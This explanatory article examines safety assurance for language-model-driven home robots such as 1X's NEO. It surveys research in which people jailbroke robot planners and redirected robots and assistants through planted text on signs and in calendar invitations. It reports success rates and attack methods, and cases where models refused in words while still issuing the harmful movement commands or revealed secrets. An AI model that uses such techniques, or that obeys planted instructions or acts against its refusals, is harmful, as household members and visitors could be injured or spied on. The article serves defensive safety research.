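# Safety assurance for language-model-driven robots in homes

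## What is a language-model-driven home robot, and what does it mean to assure its safety?

A language-model-driven home robot takes spoken or written requests from the people in a household, uses a language model to work out what to do, and does it with its arms. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of the text they receive. In a robot, the model's output leads to movement in a room with people in it, who can't simply ignore it as they could a chatbot's text.

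The hardest safety questions concern general-purpose home robots. These are mobile robots with one or more arms that companies sell for many household tasks, including tasks the maker never listed. A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't qualify because it has one job and no arms. The best-known example of a general-purpose home robot is NEO, a humanoid robot from the company 1X. Assuring the safety of such a robot means giving people outside the company good grounds to believe that it is safe enough to live with. What counts as good grounds depends a great deal on how the robot turns words into movement.

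### From a request to a moving arm

Suppose the owner says "bring me a cup of tea". Microphones pick up the sound, and speech-recognition software turns it into text. NEO has four microphones, and its makers promise software that recognises when someone is addressing the robot, so it responds only then (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*).

The text goes to the planner, the language model that turns an instruction and a description of the scene into a sequence of robot actions. Here the sequence might be to go to the kitchen, fill the kettle, switch it on, wait, pour, and carry the cup back. The owner never mentioned boiling water, so the planner has to draw on its training to include that step, and to adjust the plan if there is a toddler on the kitchen floor.

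The robot must then convert each step into motion. In one design, the planner chooses from a library of skills, such as grasping a handle or opening a door, which engineers have programmed or trained one at a time. SayCan, an early research system, worked this way. In the newer design, a single vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the movements directly. A robot can also combine the two, using a planner to divide the job into steps and a vision-language-action model to carry them out. NEO has a built-in language model for conversation and a separate model, Redwood AI, for chores. In *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, Abdullahi describes NEO's AI as a mix of OpenAI's models and 1X's own.

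Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field, write such a model as a probability distribution over the next action:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$$

Here $l$ is the instruction, $o_{\le t}$ is the camera and joint-sensor readings up to time $t$, $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters learned in training. Inside the model, a visual encoder turns images into lists of numbers, a language model combines them with the words of the request, and an action decoder turns the result into joint commands. Some decoders produce a sequence of future actions from one observation. This makes the motion smoother, but the model replans less often, so it may not detect a child who steps forward mid-sequence until the next observation.

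The training method also affects safety. Engineers collect demonstrations, often by steering a robot themselves, and adjust $\theta$ to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. In Li and colleagues' formulation, training minimises the average of $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$ over all demonstrations. This formula has no term for harm, so a model trained only this way will avoid scalding people to the extent that its demonstrators did, in situations that resemble theirs.

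The last stage is the motor controller, conventional software that compares each joint's position with its target many times a second and adjusts the motors. It has no information about what the robot is handling or who is nearby. Sensors measure the result of each movement and feed it back to the robot's software. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, July 2026) describes new NEO hands with touch sensors that can detect a grape starting to slip, so that the hand switches from pinching the grape to supporting it from below.

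1X and remote operators can also connect to NEO from outside the house. The robot has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. According to the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an onboard Nvidia chip lets it make basic decisions without a constant link to a data centre, but 1X still sends software updates over the network. For a chore NEO does not know, the owner can book a 1X employee, called an Expert, to guide the robot remotely. The owner can also pilot it from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset.

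The robot may also control other devices. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, reported that 1X employees were using spare NEO heads, without bodies, to control devices around their houses. In one video, a head started a film on a television after a spoken request. A bad instruction could therefore have effects through those devices as well as through the robot's arms.

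| Stage | How a wrong instruction can enter | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | The software mishears, or accepts an order from a child, a guest or a television | A check on who is speaking; a question back to the owner |
| Planner | The speaker talks the model out of a refusal; the model treats text in the room as an order; the plan overlooks a danger | The model's own refusal; a separate check on the plan |
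| Skills or vision-language-action model | Training data contained bad demonstrations; a misleading image changes the action | A separate check on each action; a shorter list of permitted skills |
| Motor controller | A target is reachable but dangerous in this spot | Caps on force and speed; a protective stop |
| Sensors | A dirty lens or a hidden object gives a false picture of the room | A second sensor of a different type |
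| Network connection | An intruder uses the owner's account or alters an update | Strong login; signed updates; a stop that works offline |
| Remote operator | The operator makes a mistake or cannot see enough | The owner's consent to each session; rooms that the robot may not enter |

A guardrail is a separate check on the robot's inputs, plans or actions that can block or change them. Guardrails on robots must work quickly. Li and colleagues point out that the delay added by a safety check can make a correct decision useless because it comes too late. A program can take two seconds to check a chatbot's reply before the user sees it, but that is too long when a robot is already tipping a kettle.

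Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two kinds of wrong instruction. A jailbreak comes from the person addressing the robot, who words it so that the model does what it would otherwise refuse. Researchers have already jailbroken robots of this kind. A prompt injection consists of instructions that a third party has planted in material the robot reads, sees or hears, and that the model then treats as commands. Unlike a jailbreak, it can make the robot misbehave when the user doesn't want it to. Li and colleagues trace both weaknesses to the robot's language model, which has the known vulnerabilities of a chatbot.

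### The home as a place to work

Industrial robots have traditionally worked behind a fence, on a short list of tasks, among trained people. Before a robot starts, an engineer works out what could go wrong and chooses protective measures. Компьютерра contrasts the predictable factory line, where parts are always in the same position under steady light, with a flat where the cat is asleep on the keyboard and somebody moved the cups to another cupboard last night.

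Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, makes a similar comparison in Koetsier's (2026) *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*. Cass describes a family home as having children, pets, clutter, unpredictable movement, changing light and half-hidden objects, and argues that humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in building systems to learn from failures. Cass's employer would profit if robot makers bought more data, which is a reason for some caution about the ten-year figure but not about the description of the home.

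A home also has stairs, hot pans and knives, and a two-legged robot can fall. Cutting the power usually stops a factory arm safely, but if a walking robot loses power while carrying a full teapot, both may fall on anyone nearby. The household has no safety engineer, so the owner, who has probably not read the whole manual, decides whether NEO may work while a two-year-old plays in the kitchen.

In safety engineering, a hazard is a possible source of harm, such as boiling water or a finger-sized gap in a joint. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Suppose a robot scalds someone once in every 100,000 cups of tea it makes. A household that drinks four cups a day would wait almost seventy years, on average, for an accident, and would reasonably call the robot safe. But 1X aims to build 10,000 home robots in its California factory's first year, according to The Next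 Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. Ten thousand robots making tea at the same rate would scald about 146 people a year, though no single family could detect the problem from its own experience.

Foreseeable misuse is use that the maker did not intend but could reasonably have predicted. It is common in homes, where children will try to ride the robot and someone will send it upstairs with a pan of hot oil. Three guests discussed the problem at a round table that 刘 (2026) published in *人形机器人叩响消费市场，离走进家庭还有多远？*. One of them, the video producer and early user Pan Tianhong, wanted to know whether the joints could pinch fingers and whether the motors would quickly release their force if somebody picked the robot up.

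The open-ended task list makes each of these difficulties worse. The maker of an electric kettle can list nearly everything that people will do with it. 1X advertises NEO for laundry, shelves and tidying, and offers to have an Expert guide it through any chore it does not know. In a January 2026 press release, 1X said the robot could generate and carry out actions "across countless scenarios". The maker of such a robot cannot assess every scenario individually, so it needs a safety argument that also covers tasks it has not thought of.

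### What is on sale in late 2026

1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025 at $20,000, with a $499 monthly subscription to follow. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists a height of 5 feet 6 inches and a weight of 66 pounds (30 kg), which is light for a humanoid. 1X says the robot can lift up to 154 pounds (70 kg) and carry 55 pounds (25 kg), with a payload of 18 pounds (8 kg) for each arm, so it could easily lift a full kettle. Its hands can move at 8 metres a second, or about 29 km/h. Its listed speeds are 1.4 metres a second for walking and 6.2 for running.

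The evidence up to early November 2026 shows orders for NEO but no confirmed delivery to a paying customer. The Next Web reported that robots from the Hayward factory would go to internal testing, including a home-testing programme, before customer deliveries began. 1X planned to reach its first private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. On 3 November Koetsier still called NEO "upcoming" and noted that the chief executive had promised robots in homes within the year. In its October article, Компьютерра gave only 2026 as the planned date, although it announced in the headline that humanoids had finally come to people's flats.

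It is harder to establish how much of the work NEO does without a person. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day with the robot around the time of its launch. According to Компьютерра's account of her visit, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled NEO for every task it performed, which included loading forks into a dishwasher, wiping a table, folding a sweater and fetching water from a fridge. Børnich, the chief executive, has said openly that operators would do a significant part of the early work, and that the first buyers would have to accept that staff could see them and their homes through the cameras. The operator connects only at an agreed time and with the owner's permission, and a ring of light on the robot's head shows that a session is under way. By June 2026, 1X was advertising that NEO "works autonomously by default". A month later 钟, citing *Wired*,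 reported that engineers had programmed some of the movements in the new hand demonstrations beforehand or controlled them live.

Other companies offer robots at different prices and for different jobs. Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour for a cleaning humanoid. De La Cruz (2026) reported in *Present-Day Developments* that a San Francisco woman who tried it was satisfied with the work, though a human operator controlled the robot remotely. The robot worked in a private home, but because a human was controlling it, the trial provides little evidence of how a language model would behave there. 刘 reported in September 2026 that a company in Shanghai showed humanoids for personal and family use at roughly 10,000 to 20,000 yuan, less than a fifth of NEO's price. They film, follow their owner and perform programmed movements, which are much simpler tasks than cooking. UniX AI's Panther, a humanoid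 for making breakfast and cleaning rooms, is a closer competitor to NEO.

The historian Emily Kate Genatowski shared a home with a humanoid robot for a year, as Alvy (2026) recounts in *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»*. The robot broke crockery and weighed 60 kg in its transport case, and no insurance company would cover it.

### What assurance asks for

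Jang and colleagues call NEO "the safest, most affordable, and most capable humanoid on earth". A buyer cannot check this promise because it doesn't specify a test, a rival robot or a measure of safety. Safety assurance requires evidence that someone with no stake in the company can check. That person must be able to see what the testers did, repeat it, and reach a different conclusion if the facts support one.

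Some of 1X's claims come closer. Its product page gives a Head Injury Criterion below 250. This score, long used in car-safety testing, is calculated from how sharply and for how long a head accelerates in an impact, so a laboratory could measure it. But the page does not state what hit the head or at what speed, and the score would depend on whether the impact was a slow nudge from a padded forearm, a blow from a hand at full speed or the whole robot falling over. The other three entries under "Safety" on that page are the soft body, the absence of pinch points and the light tendon-driven joints. All four entries concern the robot's body, and none covers what its models might make the robot do, such as hand a child a knife, which is dangerous however gently the robot moves.

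A safety case is the usual way to bring such evidence together. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For example, NEO's maker might claim that the robot can safely make tea in a kitchen where small children are present. The maker would list the hazards, explain what controls each one, and attach the test results, including the failures. A critic could then challenge a particular step, for instance by showing that every child in the tests stood still. A good safety case also covers foreseeable misuse. The protective functions it relies on, such as an emergency stop, need their own evidence, which is the subject of functional safety.

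Demonstration videos fall well short of assuring safety. As Koetsier argues, a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do in ideal conditions but not how it handles the rare, messy situations that determine whether it is safe. It may not even show whether a person was controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) found that, of ten videos from robot makers, three stated that the robot was acting by itself, one had a partial label and five had no label. The site did not check the tenth, from 1X. The sample is small, and a label doesn't prove what the robot did, but anyone can watch the same videos and repeat the count.

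Interpreting records from real homes also requires knowing who was in control. A thousand incident-free hours with a remote employee at the controls are evidence about the employee and the hardware, but very little evidence about the model that is supposed to take over. Jang and colleagues also promise that NEO will grow in abilities "with every software update", so each test result needs to be recorded with its software version, and somebody has to decide which tests to run again when the version changes.

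## How easily can a person giving commands get a robot to do harm?

The language models inside robots refuse most plainly harmful requests, but in published tests, modest changes of wording have overcome many of those refusals. The simplest of these jailbreaks need no technical skill. Most of the experiments used models that are now old and robots less capable than NEO, so their success rates may not apply to current systems.

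### The first jailbreak of a robot on sale

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) reported the first successful jailbreak of an unmodified commercial robot, Unitree's Go2, a robot dog that passes its owner's spoken commands to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The team also tested the Jackal, a wheeled research vehicle with a GPT-4o planner, and Nvidia's Dolphins, a language model for self-driving cars.

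The researchers had a different level of access to each system. Nvidia publishes Dolphins in full, so the researchers could inspect all of it. They knew the Jackal's design and its planner's standing instructions but could not alter the conventional software that steers the vehicle. They could only talk to the Go2, as any owner or visitor could.

For each system, the researchers chose seven harmful tasks and tested each way of asking 35 times, five times per task. The Dolphins tasks were driving manoeuvres, such as running into pedestrians. The Jackal and the Go2 shared a list that included colliding with a person, blocking a fire exit and secretly watching people.

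| Way of asking | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 5 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| Automated attack designed for chatbots | 9 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 17 of 35 |
| Fixed template around the request | 33 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| Fixed rewording of the request | 35 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| RoboPAIR, an automated attack designed for robots | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

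RoboPAIR uses one language model to reword the request and others to grade the result, for up to ten rounds. One grade measures whether the robot could carry out the commands in the answer. The older chatbot attack lacks that check, and often produced commands the robot did not have or a story about the harmful act.

For a household, the two fixed methods matter more than RoboPAIR because they did almost as well without needing software or feedback from earlier attempts. Robey and colleagues ask whether automated attacks on robots are necessary.

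A success meant something different on each system. Dolphins only wrote driving plans, and no car moved. In one published example the Jackal drove towards a person, but several others ended with a written answer. On the Go2, the team counted a trial as a success only if the robot physically did what the request described, which makes its 35 out of 35 the most convincing of the three results. The robot dog's actions were modest, though. It walked a metre, sat or lay down, or took a photograph.

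The researchers told all three manufacturers about their findings before publishing. The university's announcement, *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots to Increase Safety* (Wojcik, 2024), quotes co-author George Pappas as saying that language models were at that moment "just not safe enough when integrated with the physical world".

### Harm depends on the scene

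A model that refuses to explain bomb-making may still agree to walk a robot into somebody. Robey and colleagues argue that chatbot developers have an easier problem than robot developers. Instructions for a bomb are harmful in almost any conversation, so a developer can train a model to recognise and refuse them. An order to walk forward one metre is harmful only if a person is standing there, and the model can't tell that from the words without information about the robot's surroundings.

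Whether most household requests are safe depends on the situation. "Put the pan on the floor" is reasonable during a kitchen clear-out but dangerous when the pan is hot and a baby is crawling past. A filter that checks for violent words would approve the request both times. Robey and colleagues conclude that the robots they tested were "fundamentally unaligned", meaning that the robots' training had not made them behave acceptably even when nobody tried hard to deceive them.

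Some of these successes were arguably not failures of safety, because owners want a robot dog to walk a metre when they ask, and doing so in an empty laboratory hurts nobody. But in the trials with the fixed rewording, the conversation already contained the harmful purpose. The model had the information it needed to refuse and did not connect it with the movement.

Better training might fix that, but it would not help when the speaker never reveals the purpose and the camera can't see the baby, because the model has nothing to base a refusal on. Some protection therefore has to come from parts of the robot that work regardless of the model's output.

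The Go2's list of permitted commands let its language model turn off the robot's obstacle avoidance. The researchers found that a jailbroken Go2 would do this and then walk into whatever was in its way. The Jackal's designers had prevented its planner from adjusting the sensors or overriding the conventional control software.

A planner should have no command that disables a protective function. If it has one, anyone who can jailbreak the planner can also remove the protection against a jailbroken planner. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, goes further and recommends that the language model should not control the motors directly and should have access only to the tools it needs. Keeping protections on takes more thought for a home robot than for a robot dog. A machine that loads dishwashers and helps people out of chairs must touch objects and people, so its maker can't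 leave obstacle avoidance on all the time. The maker can still ensure that nothing a person says changes the limits on how fast and how hard the robot touches them.

### Refusing in words while acting

In *BadRobot*, a few months before RoboPAIR, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) jailbroke robot arms in a system they had built from commercial parts. They assumed an attacker who could only speak to the robot and knew nothing about the model inside. They identified three kinds of failure.

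In a contextual jailbreak, the speaker places the request in an invented situation to get past the model's usual refusals, so that both its words and its actions become harmful. This is the attack most similar to an ordinary chatbot jailbreak. But when Zhang and colleagues tried five types of ordinary jailbreak from the internet on GPT-4-turbo, each worked less well than making the harmful request directly, because the model stopped acting as a robot and produced no usable commands.

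A robot can refuse a command aloud while carrying it out, which Zhang and colleagues call safety misalignment. The planner produces both a spoken reply and a list of commands for the arm, so the model can apologize in the reply and still include the harmful movement in the commands. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to training, which has given models far more practice at refusing in ordinary language than at withholding a line of code. A parent who heard the refusal from the next room would assume the robot had not acted, and so would a safety tester who recorded only the spoken replies.

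In conceptual deception, the speaker describes a harmful act by its physical steps instead of its purpose. The model does not foresee the harm, so its reply sounds cooperative. The speaker is deliberately exploiting the scene problem discussed earlier.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 277 harmful requests, covering physical harm, privacy violations, fraud, sabotage and other categories, and gave them to planners based on five models.

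| Model | Plain request | Contextual jailbreak | Safety misalignment | Conceptual deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 25% | 83% | 66% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 54% | 49% |
| Yi-vision | 49% | 79% | 65% | 74% |
| Llava-1.5-7b | 24% | 40% | 36% | 58% |

GPT-4o resisted the attacks better than GPT-4-turbo, although overall the two accepted about the same share of plain requests, which used no trick. Acceptance of plain requests varied widely by type of harm. GPT-4-turbo accepted 79% of those for sabotage and GPT-4o accepted 64%, while both accepted hardly any to violate someone's privacy.

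The team then connected GPT-4-turbo to real robot arms, with a microphone and a camera, and tried 35 requests for each attack. The arms carried out the harmful command in 69% of trials on average (24 of 35), compared with 23% (8 of 35) when the researchers simply asked.

### From a harmful plan to a harmful movement

A harmful plan can injure someone only if the robot can execute it. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks on these robots, calls this requirement "policy executability", meaning that the model must produce valid commands that suit both the robot's software and its physical limits. Early jailbreaks often failed to meet this requirement. In 2024 Lu and colleagues published POEX, an attack on language-model planners designed around executability. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), they found that many jailbreaks produced plans that looked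 harmful but used non-existent commands, contained logical errors or required movements the robot's arm couldn't make.

The POEX attack uses full access to a model's internals to optimise the wording of a request, and selects for plans that a robot can carry out. Lu and colleagues confirmed it on real robots and in simulators, according to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026). The wording can also work on a model whose internals the attacker has never seen. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried POEX and RoboPAIR on a simulated household robot with a GPT-4o planner. Without a guardrail, each attack caused the intended harm in about half of the attempts.

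Blindfold, the most recent of these attacks, disguises a harmful goal as a series of actions that each look innocent. In *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prepared the instructions on their own computer and tried each one only once on the target. They tested eight models in a simulated home, using 187 harmful goals and a safeguard that checked both the request and the resulting plan. On every model, more than 80% of the instructions got past the safeguard.

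Huang and colleagues call that figure the attack success rate, but getting past a safeguard is not yet harm. They measured separately how many of the instructions that got through led to the intended result. The chance of harm is the product of the two:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{passes the safeguard}) \times P(\text{robot carries it out} \mid \text{passes the safeguard})$$

For GPT-4o, their detailed breakdown gives 0.932 × 0.776, or about 72%. The same goals in plain words gave 0.274 × 0.264, or about 7%, so the disguise made harm roughly ten times as likely. (Elsewhere the paper puts the highest execution rate for any model at 74.5%, which would lower 72% to 69%.)

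The team also tried 20 instructions on a real robot arm with a GPT-4o planner. Eighteen got past the safeguard, and the arm carried out 12. The arm's built-in safe mode, which restricts speed, acceleration and joint angles, was on throughout and did not prevent these actions. The researchers made the attack easier by giving the model the objects' coordinates, so it did not have to find them by sight. A toy stood in for the human victim, so the experiment did not measure how badly the slowed movements would have hurt a person.

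Huang and colleagues noticed that larger and commercial models carried out more of the harmful instructions they accepted than small models did. In many of these experiments, people were protected because the robot could not do what it was told. As planners improve, a robot that accepts a harmful instruction becomes more likely to complete it.

Vision-language-action models have a further weakness because they use the instruction to calculate every action in a task. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that altered text therefore affects the robot repeatedly, as it changes the robot's movement, the movement changes the scene, and the changed scene affects the next movement. Li and colleagues describe work by Jones and others, who found that text attacks could make common models of this type produce any movement in their range and that the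 effect often persisted during the task.

The text of an attack doesn't have to resemble a harmful request. A model trained only to imitate demonstrations hasn't learned to refuse anything, so the attacker has no refusal to overcome. If the robot also uses a planner, the planner may refuse, but only if the instruction passes through it before reaching the model.

### How much these experiments prove

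The perfect scores come from only a few tasks. On the Go2, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials, which were five repetitions of seven tasks. If those trials were independent, its true success rate would be above 92% with 95% confidence. But repeating one task reveals little about others, and counting each task only once lowers that bound to 65%. The researchers also chose the tasks, and nobody has drawn a representative sample of what a malicious or careless person would ask a robot to do at home.

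None of the machines closely resembles NEO. The Go2 has no arms, and the laboratory robot arms had no legs or wheels. Simulators leave out many causes of failed movements, such as slipping grips and poor light, so attacks may succeed more often in simulation than in a real home. Injuries may also be more serious in a real home, because the simulations don't include hazards such as a person holding a boiling kettle.

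The age of the tested models is a bigger problem. BadRobot and RoboPAIR used models from 2024 or earlier. Blindfold's eight targets included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the October 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues still used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2. Results from one model are a poor guide to how another will behave. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a test of robot software in which some models proposed forbidden actions up to 4.8 times as often as others.

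The best evidence on newer models comes from *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed models 590 images of scenes that a robot or a self-driving car might face, each with one harmful and one harmless instruction, and asked them to answer "accept" or "deny". When the instructions were worded plainly, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash rejected between 94% and 98% of the harmful ones. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which is made specifically for robots, rejected 88%, the lowest rate of the five models.

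Yeke and colleagues then attacked only the Gemini robotics model, using RoboPAIR and the three BadRobot methods. Success rates varied greatly across the six image collections.

| Attack on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual deception | 29% | 99% |
| RoboPAIR | 17% | 81% |
| Contextual jailbreak | 1% | 47% |
| Safety misalignment | 1% | 30% |

Conceptual deception succeeded at least 94% of the time on four of the six collections. This fits Robey and colleagues' argument that developers have made progress against requests that sound suspicious, but much less against requests whose danger becomes clear only when someone imagines the result. The low figures for safety misalignment are less reassuring than they look, because that failure means saying no while issuing the command anyway, and a test that accepts a single word as the whole answer can't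 detect it.

No robot moved in these tests, and the model did not have to produce a plan. No one appears to have published results on jailbreaking a physical robot controlled by a 2026 model, so it is unclear whether the newer models are considerably safer in that setting or whether their greater skill outweighs their better refusals.

### Who in a household might do this

Robey et al. and Zhang et al. both reassure readers that an attacker would need physical access to the robot. That is a real barrier when the robot is in a locked laboratory, but everyone who lives in or visits a home already has that access. An owner who gets the robot to do harm could also endanger a partner, children and visitors, who share the rooms with the robot and may never have agreed to have it there.

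The most worrying case is an abusive partner or relative, who has months to try different wordings in private and keep the ones that work. Blindfold requires an attacker who has observed the room beforehand, which a resident has already done. Spying may be a more likely aim than violence. Of the three plain requests that succeeded on the Go2, two were for covert surveillance, a task that was attempted only five times.

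Robey and colleagues also gave the Go2 five codewords and asked it to keep them secret. It refused to reveal them in all 25 trials when the researchers asked directly, but revealed them in all 25 when they used a fixed template. A home robot might store the burglar alarm code or the hours when someone is out.

An abuser who owns the robot may not need a jailbreak. NEO's owner can pilot it remotely, and the planner's refusals offer no protection against someone piloting the robot directly. An abuser could hurt people without a robot, but a robot lets them act from a distance and blame a malfunction afterwards.

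Children can get a robot to do harm without bad intentions. They repeat a refused request, change it a little, and invent games that include the robot. The results for plain requests therefore matter as much for children as the jailbreak results do. In the BadRobot study, the real arm obeyed about a quarter of harmful commands when simply asked. A fixed wording that worked could also spread around a school within days, and a child who tried it might be no better than the model at predicting the consequences.

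A guest, a babysitter or a tradesman has less time and probably doesn't know how the robot works. But people who could only speak to the Go2 still got it to follow harmful commands, and Blindfold needed only one attempt at each instruction. A guest who had found a working phrase online would need only a minute alone with the robot.

Voice recognition would help stop guests and children from getting a robot to do harm, if the robot accepted risky orders only from adults whose voices it recognised. The robot would still have to obey anyone who shouts "stop". Voice recognition would not protect against an abusive owner, whose voice the robot would accept. A rule that only the owner may give orders would even increase that person's control over everyone else in the house.

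## Can outsiders take over a home robot through what it sees, reads or connects to?

An outsider can give a home robot an order without speaking to it. Researchers have redirected robots and household assistants with a printed sign, a note on a table and a calendar invitation, all examples of prompt injection. The owner may have done nothing unusual and may never find out. Intruders have also taken over consumer robots through weak passwords and faulty software, without deceiving a language model.

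### Why a notice can pass for an order

Most software keeps commands separate from the material it works on, so a word processor does not print a letter just because the letter contains the word "print". A language model lacks that separation. Before each decision, the robot's software combines the maker's standing instructions, the owner's request, the camera's view and notes on earlier steps into one sequence, and the model calculates a likely continuation. Markers can show which words came from the owner, and developers train models to give those words priority. But the model has learned that priority only from examples, and a persuasive notice in the camera's view can override it.

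Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested how well the priority holds in a simulated kitchen. A robot with GPT-4o-mini as its planner had to put food in the fridge, while planted text told it to break a mug and an egg. The robot carried out 20% of the harmful actions when the text was a bare instruction among its observations, and 50% when the same text was part of the task, so the model could partly distinguish observations from orders. When the text was disguised as a notice about contaminated food, the figures rose to 70% among the observations and 60% in the task. Each figure comes from only five runs, so the difference between the last two may be chance, but the robot was clearly no longer protected when the text was among its observations.

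Nagaraja and colleagues inserted the text directly into the model's input, so no camera had to read it. They therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound.

### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

The best evidence from a product in everyday use concerns Google's Gemini assistants, which read a user's email and calendar and can control household devices through Google Home. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming meetings. After the user's next ordinary reply, it switched on the boiler, opened the windows or turned on the lights in the flat.

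Google had tried to prevent this. Gemini's central model hands jobs to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for the home, and only the central model may start an agent. But the calendar agent's answer, which contained the planted text, still went back to the central model.

The researchers attacked only their own accounts. They described 14 scenarios and rated the risk of each, first without and then with the defences they proposed.

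| Scenarios | Risk as found | Risk with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user; opening the windows; stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing details of meetings; phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive speech; switching on the boiler; controlling the lights; locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam; deleting or adding calendar events; downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
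| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues rated ten of the 14 threats high or worse, which is 71%, although their paper gives 73%. They did not demonstrate all 14. They argued that phishing and the worm would follow from what they had shown, and took disinformation from someone else's earlier work.

Each rating combines impact with likelihood. Impact is the worst of four scores, for money, daily life, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, covering the attacker's equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge and preparation time, and what the victim has to do. Nearly every scenario got

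$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5$$

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". An attacker needed a laptop, some computing skill and the victim's email address.

The improved ratings leave little margin for error. The researchers judged that an attacker would need expert knowledge, a cluster of powerful processors and months of preparation to get past the defences. This lowers the average score to 7/6, or about 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any of the six scores would make the attack "moderately likely" and return the rating for opening the windows to "high". Nobody tested how much work a determined attacker would need.

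Some calendar settings block invitations from strangers, so the attack is easier for people the victim knows, such as a former partner. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which re-examines the attack, notes that the planted text works only if the assistant happens to retrieve the calendar event containing it.

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. By late June it had begun asking users to confirm sensitive actions, including control of devices. It had also introduced stricter handling of links and software that looks for planted instructions. Google said it had tested the original attacks and many variations. It called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had sent it videos of them working.

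For a household, the confirmation step matters most, because somebody has to agree before the windows open. It suits an assistant that operates a few devices a day, but a robot emptying a dishwasher takes hundreds of steps, and an owner who had to approve each one would soon approve them without looking. A robot therefore has to ask for confirmation only before a few risky actions, and something other than the model, which an attacker may have deceived, has to decide which ones.

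### Signs and notes in the robot's view

Outsiders can put words in front of a home robot without entering the house, for instance on a parcel, a leaflet or a television screen. The clearest evidence that such words can influence a physical robot comes from a test on a small robotic car in *CHAI* (2025). Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues put an obstacle in front of the car, along with a printed instruction to drive on. They photographed the scene with the car's own camera, varying the light and the positions, and counted how often the model chose to go ahead.

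GPT-4o did so in 88% of cases when the sign was on the obstacle and 93% when it stood to one side, compared with 4% without a sign. InternVL, a smaller model, did so in 54% and 42% of cases, compared with 17% without a sign. In one example, GPT-4o's answer mentioned that the car might hit something, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to continue.

Burbano and colleagues also tested drones and full-size driving, but only with simulated or recorded images. In a simulated emergency landing, a sign diverted the drone to an unsafe roof in 92% of runs. The researchers assumed an attacker who knew the model's standing instructions and could try out many signs on it beforehand. Few visitors to a home could do that, although one person could prepare a sign and share it with others. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so a robot might follow a sign that the family can't read.

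Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, tried the same idea in simulated kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. They gave six models 3,957 harmful instructions as text in the scene. The owner had asked for nothing, so only the planted text resembled an order. Attack success rates ranged from 21% for Claude 3.5 to 75% for Qwen3-VL, with GPT-4o at 59%.

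In one comparison, harmful requests succeeded 29% of the time when researchers gave them to the model directly and 57% when they placed the same words in the scene. Refusal training seems to cover direct requests better than text the model reads in its surroundings.

Several choices made this attack easier than it would be in a house. The researchers laid the text over the camera images digitally, so poor light and awkward angles didn't interfere. They used a related Qwen model to refine the texts, which may help explain why Qwen3-VL did worst. They also had GPT-4o judge which plans counted as successes.

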